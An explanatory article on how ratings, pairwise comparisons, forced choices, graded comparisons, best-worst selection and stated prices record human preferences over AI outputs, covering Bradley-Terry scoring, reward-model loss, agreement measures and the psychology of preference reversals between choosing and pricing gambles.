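# Do ratings, comparisons and forced choices measure the same human preferences over AI outputs?

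## What do the usual ways of asking about AI outputs record?

Human preference data are records of people's judgments about the output of AI systems, such as a chatbot's answer, a generated picture, or a synthetic voice. Developers use these records to train new models and to rank finished ones. The people who make the judgments, called annotators, may be paid workers with a page of guidelines, specialists with a relevant degree, or members of the public who vote on a website.

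Much of the training that uses human judgments is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the simplest version, as described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), annotators rank possible outputs, developers build a reward model from the rankings, and they then adjust the language model to produce outputs that score higher. The reward model is a separate model that assigns a score to any output, including outputs that nobody has judged. Besides rankings, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists numerical scores, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language as kinds of input.

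Anyone collecting preference data has to choose an elicitation protocol, which sets what the annotator sees, what question they are asked, and which answers count as valid. A developer who treats this choice as purely practical assumes that the annotator already has a preference and that any sensible question will reveal it.

### One pair of answers, six protocols

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why leap years exist. One answer, Plain, is correct but dull. It explains that the Earth takes about 365.24 days to circle the Sun, so the calendar adds a day every four years, except in century years not divisible by 400. The other answer, Lively, describes Julius Caesar and harvest festivals drifting through the seasons, but wrongly states that every fourth year is a leap year without exception. The table shows what one annotator might record under each protocol. The entries are made up and deliberately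 consistent with one another.

| Protocol | What the annotator sees | Possible record | Usual route to a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | One answer | Plain 6, Lively 5 (scale 1–7) | Average, or target for a regression |
| Comparison with ties | Both answers | "Plain" ("equal" also allowed) | Bradley-Terry score |
| Forced choice | Both answers | "Plain" ("equal" not allowed) | Bradley-Terry score |
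| Graded comparison | Both answers | "Plain is slightly better" | Average grade, or Bradley-Terry with a weight |
| Best-worst selection | Both answers and two more | Best: Plain. Worst: the fourth answer | Best count minus worst count |
| Stated price | Usually a whole conversation | $3.00 and $2.50 a week | Average price |

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used the first protocol. Annotators scored each response by itself from 1 to 7, with instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness alongside their own judgment. Each record holds a prompt, a response and a score. For training, the team rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and fitted a regression model by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the scores.

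Rating scales vary a good deal. In PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's judgments from 2023, participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" and never saw the corresponding number from 1 to 100. Annotators for *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) could enter fractions. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset in which each response has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a five-point scale from 0 to 4.

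The NVIDIA annotators could see both responses when they gave those ratings. This is joint evaluation, in which a person judges an option beside another. Bansal and colleagues used separate evaluation, in which a person judges an option alone. Both kinds of data look the same in a file (one response, one score), so a reader can't tell from the word "rating" whether the annotator saw one response or two.

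In a comparison with ties, the annotator reads two answers and either picks one or declares them equal. Bansal and colleagues also collected such data, but deleted every "equal" before training because their training formula did not use ties. The largest public collection comes from Arena, a website called LMArena until January 2026. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. Arena had counted more than 82 million votes by June 2026. In the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released, each vote takes one of four values: the first model, the second, a tie, or "both bad".

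Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a recoded copy of that release, converts those four labels into numbers, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 for either a loss or "both bad". Plain would get a zero from a visitor who preferred Lively and also from a visitor who found both answers useless.

A forced choice doesn't let annotators declare a tie. Wang and colleagues used this format in HelpSteer2-Preference to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder at small differences. Annotators could avoid choosing only by declaring neither response valid. The speech leaderboard TTS Arena also uses only wins and losses, according to its *Ranking*. Some projects offer more than two responses. In the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), people chose one response from four and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.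 Analysts often split such a choice into pairs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) turned 3,144 of these four-way choices into 9,432 pairs by counting the chosen response as preferred to each of the other three. The three pairs from each choice are not independent evidence, because the annotator made only one decision.

A graded comparison also records how much better the winner is. HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference use six grades, from −3 ("Response 1 is much better") to 3 ("Response 2 is much better"), with no zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Three to five people judged each sample. The team kept the three grades that agreed best, discarded the sample if those three differed by more than two points, then averaged and rounded. The result can be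 0, although no annotator could have given that grade. For example, grades of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0, and the dataset lists the two responses as equal. The team left samples with a final grade of 0 out of reward-model training.

Other graded scales use different grades. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 2 had four grades, the last of which was "negligibly better/unsure". An evaluation dashboard from NVIDIA offers five, with a tie in the middle, plus a button for "both bad".

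Best-worst selection needs a larger set, usually four items, from which the annotator names the best and the worst. Those two answers settle five of the six possible pairs, since the best beats the other three and the two in the middle beat the worst. Only the order of the middle two stays unknown. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual score:

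$$s(i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ was best} - \text{times } i \text{ was worst}}{\text{times } i \text{ appeared}}$$

If Plain appears in ten sets and is chosen as best in six and worst in one, it scores 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. An item's score depends on the other items in its sets, so each item has to appear with a good mix of others. For *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a study of how language models flatter users, annotators made 718 such judgments of praise intensity, and each sentence appeared in several sets with different sentences.

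Stated prices are the rarest of the six. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants and had each of them talk with four models. They picked a favourite opening response, later ranked the four conversations, rated each from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, between $0 and $10. The bids were hypothetical and followed the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, in which a person names a maximum price and a random draw then sets the actual price. If the drawn price is at or below the maximum, the person buys at the drawn price. Bidding above one's true maximum risks a bad purchase and bidding below it risks missing a good one, so people do best to bid their true maximum when real money is at stake. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) used the same procedure with 117 people, who rated texts from four models and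 then bid for access to the model they had selected. In both studies, people bid for access to a model, not for a single response.

### From choices to scores

Ratings and prices arrive as numbers. Comparisons arrive as wins and losses, and the standard way to get scores out of them is the Bradley-Terry model. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, lay out the reasoning. Every item *i* has a hidden value *v*, which nobody can observe directly. People's judgments of it are noisy, and the noise matters most when two items are close. The model gives the probability that A beats B as

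$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{v_A}}{e^{v_A}+e^{v_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between the two values, so adding ten to both doesn't change the prediction. If Plain's value exceeds Lively's by 0.85, the model predicts that Plain wins about 70% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88%, and a difference of zero gives 50%. The formula is one example of a response function, the rule that turns an underlying value into an answer under a given protocol. A 1–7 scale would need a different response function. The basic formula doesn't allow ties, but extensions of it do.

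A leaderboard gives each model one score, and its operators choose the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Arena's *FAQ* says the site uses the Bradley-Terry model because it has a long record with paired comparisons, is fast, and makes it easy to add further variables, which the site uses to adjust for style. Only the differences between scores matter, so their overall level is a convention. LMArena fixed the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 and expressed every other score relative to it; an item with a fixed value is called an anchor. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* also describes multiplying the raw values by 400 and adding 1000 to make them resemble chess ratings, a step it calls purely cosmetic.

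A reward model uses the same formula with one change: a neural network computes the value from the text. Wang and colleagues built theirs from a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number, *r*. During training the network scores both answers to a prompt *x*, the chosen one *y_c* and the rejected one *y_r*, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the loss

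$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no annotator has read. Developers then either generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-*n*) or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

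This loss can also use grades. Llama 2's version subtracts the grade *m* (1, 2 or 3) from the score difference inside σ, so a "much better" answer has to outscore the other by more. Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the whole loss by *m* instead, which has the same effect as showing the network a "much better" pair three times.

Comparisons remain the usual basis for training and ranking. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos call the two-way choice the most popular form of human feedback. Design Arena, a leaderboard for visual design, uses five head-to-head votes to rank four outputs completely. In October 2026 Arena reported training image generators on 5 million pairwise votes, combined with scores against written criteria. But Arena (2026) has dropped side-by-side votes and the Bradley-Terry model for agents, which work through long tasks with a single user. Its agent index instead averages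 four signals from ordinary sessions, including how often users confirm that a task is done and how often they praise or complain.

### What the numbers can bear

Two sets of scores can look alike but support different arithmetic. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, the sizes of differences are also meaningful. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30, although zero is arbitrary.

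Ratings are ordinal unless someone shows otherwise, but averaging them assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Suppose two annotators rate two outputs, Plain and Lively, on a 1–5 scale. Both give Plain a 4, while one gives Lively a 5 and the other gives it a 2. Plain has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. But if a 5 stands for something exceptional, so that the five ratings are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, the same ratings put Lively ahead, 5 to 4.

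Graded labels have the same weakness. Both of the modified losses above treat "much better" as three times "slightly better", a ratio that comes from how the options are numbered. Groups of annotators also use the options differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, grades for the general, science and coding samples cluster near −2 and 2, while those for the multilingual samples cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two annotation companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from an older source. Neither explanation is enough alone, because the company that supplied the grades near −2 and 2 had also supplied HelpSteer2-Preference, where grades cluster at zero, and the coding prompts came from the same older source as the multilingual ones.

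Bradley-Terry scores form an interval scale if the model is right, but the intervals measure how reliably one answer beats another, which can differ from how much better people think it is. If 95 of 100 annotators find Plain slightly better than Lively and the other five find it slightly worse, the Bradley-Terry gap is 2.9. If 70 find Plain much better and 30 find it slightly worse, the gap is only 0.85. Yet if a slight preference counts as 1 point and a strong one as 3, the average grade is higher in the second case, at 1.8 compared with 0.9.

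How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-*n* uses only their order. Reinforcement learning raises the expected score, which weighs the chance of a very good answer against the chance of a poor one, so stretching part of the scale can change which behavior it favors.

### Three ways for protocols to agree

Two protocols can agree in several senses. In the weakest sense, they rank outputs in the same order. In a stronger sense, their scores also differ only in unit and zero point, so a linear formula converts one set to the other. They can also agree on attribute weights, meaning how much each quality, such as accuracy or style, counts in the overall judgment.

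In a small sample, two protocols can easily rank answers in the same order while weighting their qualities differently. Suppose one answer, Plain, scores 10 for accuracy and 4 for liveliness, and another, Lively, scores 8 for each. Plain wins by 9.4 to 8.0 under a protocol that gives accuracy 90% of the weight, and by 8.2 to 8.0 under one that gives it 70%. If Lively's liveliness score rises to 9, Plain still wins at the 90% weighting, by 9.4 to 8.1, but Lively wins at 70%, by 8.3 to 8.2. In this simple additive model, protocols that produced the same order across every conceivable combination of qualities would have to share the same weights, but real samples contain far fewer combinations.

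Sometimes the study sets the weights instead of the judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used an AI judge to score each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and labeled the response with the higher average as preferred, which gave each quality a quarter of the weight. A person who simply picks between Plain and Lively weighs the qualities themselves, and their choice does not record how they did it.

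Procedure invariance is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. At minimum, it requires that if Plain scores above Lively under one protocol, it does so under every equivalent protocol. The assumption fails when there is a preference reversal, meaning that one protocol puts Plain first and another puts Lively first. Developers rely on procedure invariance whenever they convert one kind of answer into another. For example, Kirk and colleagues trained their models on preferred and rejected responses derived from PRISM's slider ratings. This assumes that people would choose the response they rated higher.

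Noise alone can make two answers differ, so a single mismatch proves little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled opinion to begin with and construct one on the spot from cues in the question, especially on the value-laden topics that matter to alignment research. They place answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which carry no signal, to genuine preferences. Procedure invariance doesn't apply to answers near the non-attitude end, because the annotator had no preference before being asked.

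## When should two ways of asking give the same answer?

Researchers can interpret a mismatch between protocols better if they first specify how annotators turn judgments into answers and calculate how often the two protocols would disagree even if an annotator's judgment never changed.

### From a value to an answer

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a hidden value lies behind noisy judgments. We can extend this assumption to every protocol by giving each output *i* a single value *v* and each way of asking its own response function and random error. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also distinguishes a person's hidden state from the noisy report that a researcher sees.

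Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, write out the model for two protocols, a forced choice and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\Phi\big(\beta_1(v_i-v_j)\big), \qquad P(i \text{ gets a thumbs-up})=\Phi\big(\beta_0(v_i-t)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape much like the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. The threshold *t* is the value at which an output has an even chance of a thumbs-up, so a rating amounts to a comparison with an imagined standard. The two β terms represent precision, so a higher β means less random error. Each protocol has its own β because one may be noisier than the other. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They found that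 comparisons were typically quicker and less noisy per answer than numerical scores, though each comparison usually carried less information.

A 1–5 scale has four thresholds instead of one. For a slider or a stated price, the simplest model is the value itself plus error. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) models numerical scores this way.

Win rates alone can't show whether the error comes from differences between consistent annotators or from inconsistency among annotators who share the same values. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that every annotator is perfectly consistent but has personal biases about each answer. They note that the same formula follows if each answer has a fixed value and each comparison includes a random element.

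### Same order, same differences

With enough answers, two protocols must put a pair of outputs in the same order if both depend on the same values and both response functions rise with value. For comparisons, this means that the chance of winning grows with the difference in value and is 50% when there is no difference. For ratings, it means that a more valuable output is more likely to reach each grade above the lowest, a condition that *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) calls the split criterion. That output then also has a higher average rating, because the average on a 1–5 scale equals 1 plus the sum of the chances of reaching at least 2, 3, 4 and 5. Renumbering the grades doesn't change this order as long as higher grades get higher numbers.

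Two ways of asking can agree on the order of outputs without agreeing on the size of the differences between them. Suppose annotators use a 1–5 scale, their errors have a standard deviation of one point, and they round to the nearest grade. Outputs worth 2.5 and 3.5 will average about 2.52 and 3.48, which is close to the true gap of 1. Outputs worth 3.8 and 4.8 will average about 3.75 and 4.51, a gap of only 0.76, because the scale stops at 5 and errors near the top mostly lower the rating. In a comparison, the better output wins equally often in both pairs. Both methods order the outputs correctly, but the second gap looks smaller than the first only in the ratings.

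The differences match only if the average rating is a linear function of value over the range in use, or if the analyst knows the curve and corrects for it. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) reports that a linear formula fitted the relation between average ratings and comparison-based scores well. But judging the visible quality of a picture is a narrower task than judging a chatbot's answer, so the result may not carry over.

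Even then, the two sets of scores may have different units. Goldberger and Rudi point out that doubling every value and threshold while halving both precisions leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Comparisons therefore measure gaps relative to the annotators' own error. The image-quality project, for example, defined one unit as the gap that 75% of observers can see.

The comparisons must also fit the formula that turns them into scores. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply, so if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 84% of the time. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that preference probabilities fit the model only if each answer can be assigned one number so that the odds for every pair are the ratio of its two numbers, which is equivalent to the multiplication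 rule. When real data violate this rule, training still produces the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the data on average, with more weight on the pairs that annotators compared more often. The same people can therefore produce different scores if they compare different pairs.

As Sun and colleagues argue, a developer who only wants to pick the best answer can ignore this. But reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the answers' scores are.

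### Disagreement without a change of mind

Take two outputs worth 3.4 and 3.1 to the same annotator. Rounded to whole numbers, both get a 3. But if the annotator has to choose, and the choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula with one rating point as its unit, the first output wins 57% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(3.4-3.1)}} = 0.574$$

One protocol records a tie and the other records a winner, which is the less valuable output 43% of the time.

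Random error can offset some of the distortion from rounding. If many annotators rate these outputs and their errors have a standard deviation of half a point, some will give a 4 and some a 2, and the average ratings will be about 3.40 and 3.10. Rounding distorts ratings most when annotators are precise and agree with each other.

For individual answers, though, error is a plain cost. Suppose each protocol matches the true preference on 80% of pairs and the errors are independent. The protocols agree when both are right or both are wrong:

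$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

So the two protocols agree on only 68% of pairs, even though both measure the same preference. Asking the same question twice under one protocol would also give 68% agreement.

That calculation treats every pair as equally hard. Goldberger and Rudi have a formula for the chance that a comparison of two randomly chosen items matches their true order, and it simplifies to

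$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(k)$$

where *k* is the standard deviation of the true gaps divided by that of the error. Accuracy is 65% when *k* is 0.5, 75% when it is 1, and 90% when it is 3. The same annotators will therefore look much less accurate on pairs of similar answers from one model than on pairs from a strong and a weak model. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a *k* of about 1.4, and two such protocols would agree on about 73% of pairs, not 68%, because both are nearly always right about the wide gaps.

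Differences in annotators' thresholds also cause mismatches, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce them. If lenient annotators rate Plain and strict ones rate Lively, Plain can get the higher average even though every annotator prefers Lively. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) makes the general point that a difference in ratings may reflect different underlying values or only different thresholds, and that an analyst can't tell which from the ratings without assuming something about the thresholds. A comparison avoids this problem because the same person judges both outputs by the same standard.

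### When averaged ratings reverse a preference

Developers usually compare whole systems by averaging ratings over many outputs. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) proves that averaging can put the worse system first. The proof assumes an ideal annotator who has a value between 0 and 5 for every output, sees the grades as equally spaced, and wants the system with the higher average value. The annotator's only imperfection is having to round each value up to a whole number, so that any value above 1 and up to 2, for example, becomes a 2.

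Let *u* be the value of an output and *r* the amount that rounding adds to it. Each rating is *u* + *r*, so for two systems X and Y,

$$\bar R_X-\bar R_Y=(\bar u_X-\bar u_Y)-(\bar r_Y-\bar r_X)$$

where a bar denotes an average and *R* is the rating. Suppose X is truly better, so the first bracket is positive. If rounding adds more to Y than to X, and the difference is larger than X's true lead, the right-hand side is negative and Y gets the higher average rating. Since rounding up always adds less than one point, this can happen only when the true lead is less than one point.

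For example, suppose X produces two outputs worth 1.9 each, while Y produces one worth 1.1 and one worth 2.1. X has the higher average value, 1.9 to 1.6. Rounding these values up gives ratings of 2 and 2 for X, and 2 and 3 for Y, so Y has the higher average rating, 2.5 to 2. The rounding adds 0.1 to each of X's outputs and 0.9 to each of Y's.

Rounding to the nearest whole number doesn't remove the problem. If one system's two outputs are worth 2.4 each, both round to 2, while another system's outputs worth 1.6 and 2.6 round to 2 and 3, so the system with the lower average value still gets the higher average rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky observe that a lead of less than a point is normal, because most new systems improve only a little on the old ones.

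Still, the example depends on annotators making no errors. If they make independent errors of half a point before rounding, the expected ratings in the first example become roughly 2.4 for X and 2.1 for Y, which restores the true order. Surveys also provide some reassuring evidence. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people about life satisfaction on both a stepped and a continuous scale and got nearly identical regression results. The proof shows that a reversal is possible, but not how often one occurs.

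The older worry is that grades may be unequally spaced, which researchers have argued about for almost a century. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) cites defenders of averaging, who consider the usual methods robust enough, and critics, who say that an average of ordinal answers can't have equal intervals. Liddell and Kruschke (2018) side with the critics in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showing that averages of ordinal ratings can systematically reverse the true order of two groups and that combining several rating questions doesn't fix this. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) go further and argue that the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness without assuming a shape for the distribution are unlikely ever to hold.

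Kaiser and Lepinteur checked how much this matters in practice by reproducing 73 papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. If any order-preserving renumbering of the grades is allowed, about 60% of the results can change sign. But their experiments suggest that most people space the grades almost evenly, and under renumberings that fit this evidence the figure falls to about 25%. Relative sizes were less reliable than signs, and the estimated harm of unemployment compared with the benefit of income varied a great deal even under mild renumbering. If people grade chatbot answers as they grade their own lives, which is uncertain, averages will usually show the correct direction of a difference but often misstate its size.

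Two protocols can agree on every pair of outputs and still disagree about which system is better, because a comparison win rate ignores how much better each winning output is. Suppose system X's three outputs are worth 3, 3 and 0, while each of system Y's is worth 2.5. An error-free judge prefers X in two of the three pairs, but Y has the higher average value, 2.5 to 2. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may prefer a system's outputs most of the time and still not want the system, because it occasionally fails catastrophically.

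### Measuring agreement

Studies that put the same outputs through two protocols report agreement in several ways, and the choice of measure can greatly change how well the protocols seem to agree. Suppose annotators rate both outputs in each of 100 pairs and also make a forced choice between them. The ratings tie in 30 pairs. In the other 70, annotators choose the higher-rated output 56 times and the lower-rated one 14 times. Neither protocol favors the output on the left or the right.

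| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement, counting ties | 56 / 100 | 56% |
| Reversals among pairs decided under both protocols | 14 / 70 | 20% |
| Chance-corrected agreement, counting ties | (0.56 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) | 0.32 |
| Chance-corrected agreement, decided pairs only | (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) | 0.60 |

Raw agreement counts a rating tie followed by a choice as a disagreement, just like a reversal. In this example it could not have exceeded 70%, because a forced choice has no "equal" option to match the 30 ties. The reversal rate leaves out the ties, so it is the better test of whether people contradict themselves. But it doesn't show how many pairs were left out, and those are probably the closest ones. A coarser rating scale produces more ties and can lower the reversal rate just by removing the hard cases.

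Chance-corrected agreement, usually called kappa, asks how far agreement exceeds what unrelated answers would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the answers are. If two protocols agree on 90% of pairs and each picks the left output half the time, kappa is 0.8. If each picks the left output 90% of the time, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.44.

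How often answers match also depends on how many answers are possible. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged images under each protocol. All five gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs but the same score to only 5.7% of images. These percentages are not comparable, because a five-grade scale offers more ways to differ than a choice among win, tie and loss. When the ratings were converted into wins, ties and losses on the same 612 pairs, direct comparisons had a far smaller advantage, with a kappa of 0.373 against 0.306 for ratings. Both kappas measure agreement among annotators within one protocol, not agreement between the two protocols.

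Rank correlation compares two complete orderings. One version, Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Five models make ten pairs, so swapping two neighbors gives a tau of 0.8, whether they are first and second or fourth and fifth. Adding a much worse model that everybody puts last raises tau even though the judgments haven't improved. Correlations over whole systems also tend to be much higher than correlations over single outputs, because averaging removes random error. If votes are independent and two protocols are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of single judgments, but with 25 votes per pair their majorities would agree more than 99% of the time.

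None of these figures means much without repeat reliability, the rate at which people give the same answer when someone asks the same question again in the same way. Let *r₁* and *r₂* be the repeat rates of two protocols that don't allow ties. If the errors are independent, the highest agreement the protocols can reach with each other is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{(2r_1-1)(2r_2-1)}$$

Suppose that when people are asked again, they give the same answer on 82% of comparisons, but their ratings imply the same choice only 58% of the time. The ceiling on agreement between the two protocols is then 66%, so an observed agreement of 66% is no evidence that they measure different things. If both repeat rates were 90%, the ceiling would be 90%, and 66% would need an explanation. People's preferences might truly reverse between protocols, or some pairs might be easy under one protocol and hard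 under the other.

If the same annotators answered under both protocols, the right benchmark is how often they repeat their answers when asked twice under one protocol. If different groups answered, it is how often two separate groups agree under one protocol. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, annotators are perfectly consistent but have different tastes, so they would repeat every answer and still disagree with one another. Memory can also inflate the repeat rate when the second question follows soon after the first.

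A high repeat rate doesn't guarantee that the question measured what the developer intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and so answers consistently about something the developer didn't ask for. Two protocols that weight accuracy and style differently can also both have high repeat rates and still disagree, and collecting more answers won't make them agree.

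## Why do people choose one option and put a higher value on the other?

Psychologists found lasting disagreements of this kind by asking people about gambles. A simple gamble has only a few numerical attributes, so an experimenter can change one and see how people's answers change. In the 1960s, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people choose between gambles mainly by the chances of winning but price them mainly by the amounts at stake. They suspected that, for some pairs of gambles, the same person would choose one and put a higher price on the other.

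### A safe bet and a long shot

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs like the following. A safe bet gives a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. A long shot gives a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs, in dollars, are almost identical:

$$0.99\times 4-0.01\times 1=3.95, \qquad 0.33\times 16-0.67\times 2=3.94$$

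In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time but put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Two more experiments varied the kind of price and the stakes. The percentages below are shares of all the pairs people judged.

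| Experiment | Price | Stakes | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 people, 6 pairs | Selling | Imaginary | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 people, 49 pairs | Buying | Imaginary | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 people, 6 pairs | Selling | Real | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Researchers often report the reversals as a share of safe-bet choices only, which gives 83%, 51% and 56% for the three experiments.

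Most of the reversals came from the prices people put on long shots. Selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above the average payoff, while those for safe bets averaged 7 cents below it. Buying prices were close to or below the average payoff for both kinds of bet, and reversals were less common. This is the opposite of what standard theory suggests. The theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because paying for a bet changes what the buyer stands to win or lose, but none with selling prices.

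The 49 pairs in the second experiment also varied enough to show which attributes mattered in each task. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, people were more likely to price the long shot higher, but this had no effect on which bet they chose. A bigger loss on the long shot made people more likely to choose the safe bet but did not affect the prices they gave.

Random error would produce some reversals by itself. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether it could produce all of them by assuming that people have one true favorite in each pair and misreport it at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let *a* be the share of judgments that favor the safe bet both times, *d* the share that favor the long shot both times, and *b* and *c* the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then *p*, the share of cases in which the safe bet is the true favorite, must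 satisfy

$$p(1-p)=\frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

For the first experiment, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never exceed 0.25, so no pair of error rates fits the data. The same is true of the other two experiments. People who chose the safe bet reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so the reversals didn't happen simply because people were torn between the bets.

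The third experiment was meant to rule out carelessness. The experimenter tested each student alone, asked every question three times, reminded the student of the first two answers before the last one, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. The students priced the bets as sellers instead of buyers, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Eleven of the 14 students still reversed at least once in the predicted direction.

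The experimenter then tried to persuade these eleven students to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. The experimenter told the other five about a money pump, a series of trades that exploits inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4 but would rather play the safe bet. A trader can sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safe bet, buy the safe bet back for $4, and start again. They lose $2 each round and end up with neither bet. After this explanation, three more students changed an answer, and two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

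### Economists look for a flaw

Economists had grounds for doubt because most of these bets were imaginary, and even the students who played for money didn't learn how their points converted into dollars until the end. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They reused the earlier bets and paid one group a flat $7. In the other group, a random draw at the end picked one choice or price, and the participant played or sold that bet for real money.

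According to Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, people priced the long shot higher after 56% of safe-bet choices in the flat-fee group and 70% in the group with real money. Grether and Plott concluded that incentives had made the effect stronger. That is doubtful because both percentages leave out everyone who chose the long shot, and incentives may have changed who chose it. But people clearly don't reverse only because nothing is at stake. Grether and Plott also wondered whether the word "sell" made people haggle, so they asked for the exact amount of money that a person would find as good as the bet. Reversals were about as common as before.

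Other economists raised the stakes or made them more vivid. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel had 84 people compete for shares of 2,000 Swiss francs. Participants reversed 45% of their safe-bet choices, compared with 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's study. Reilly put $4 in cash on each participant's desk at the start and told some participants the average payoff of every bet. Knowing the averages reduced reversals, but they remained common. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

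People often choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and they rarely do the opposite. Braga argues that this imbalance matters more than the total number of contradictions. Some randomness is compatible with sensible decision-making, and randomness alone might lead people to contradict themselves in both directions. Standard theory has difficulty explaining why they mostly do so in one.

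### Circular choices or bad prices?

A reversal could mean that people's preferences are circular. Someone might prefer the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5, and $5 to the safe bet. Each answer would then be accurate, but it would be wrong to assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Or the person might have an orderly set of preferences when choosing and a different set when pricing, which would violate procedure invariance.

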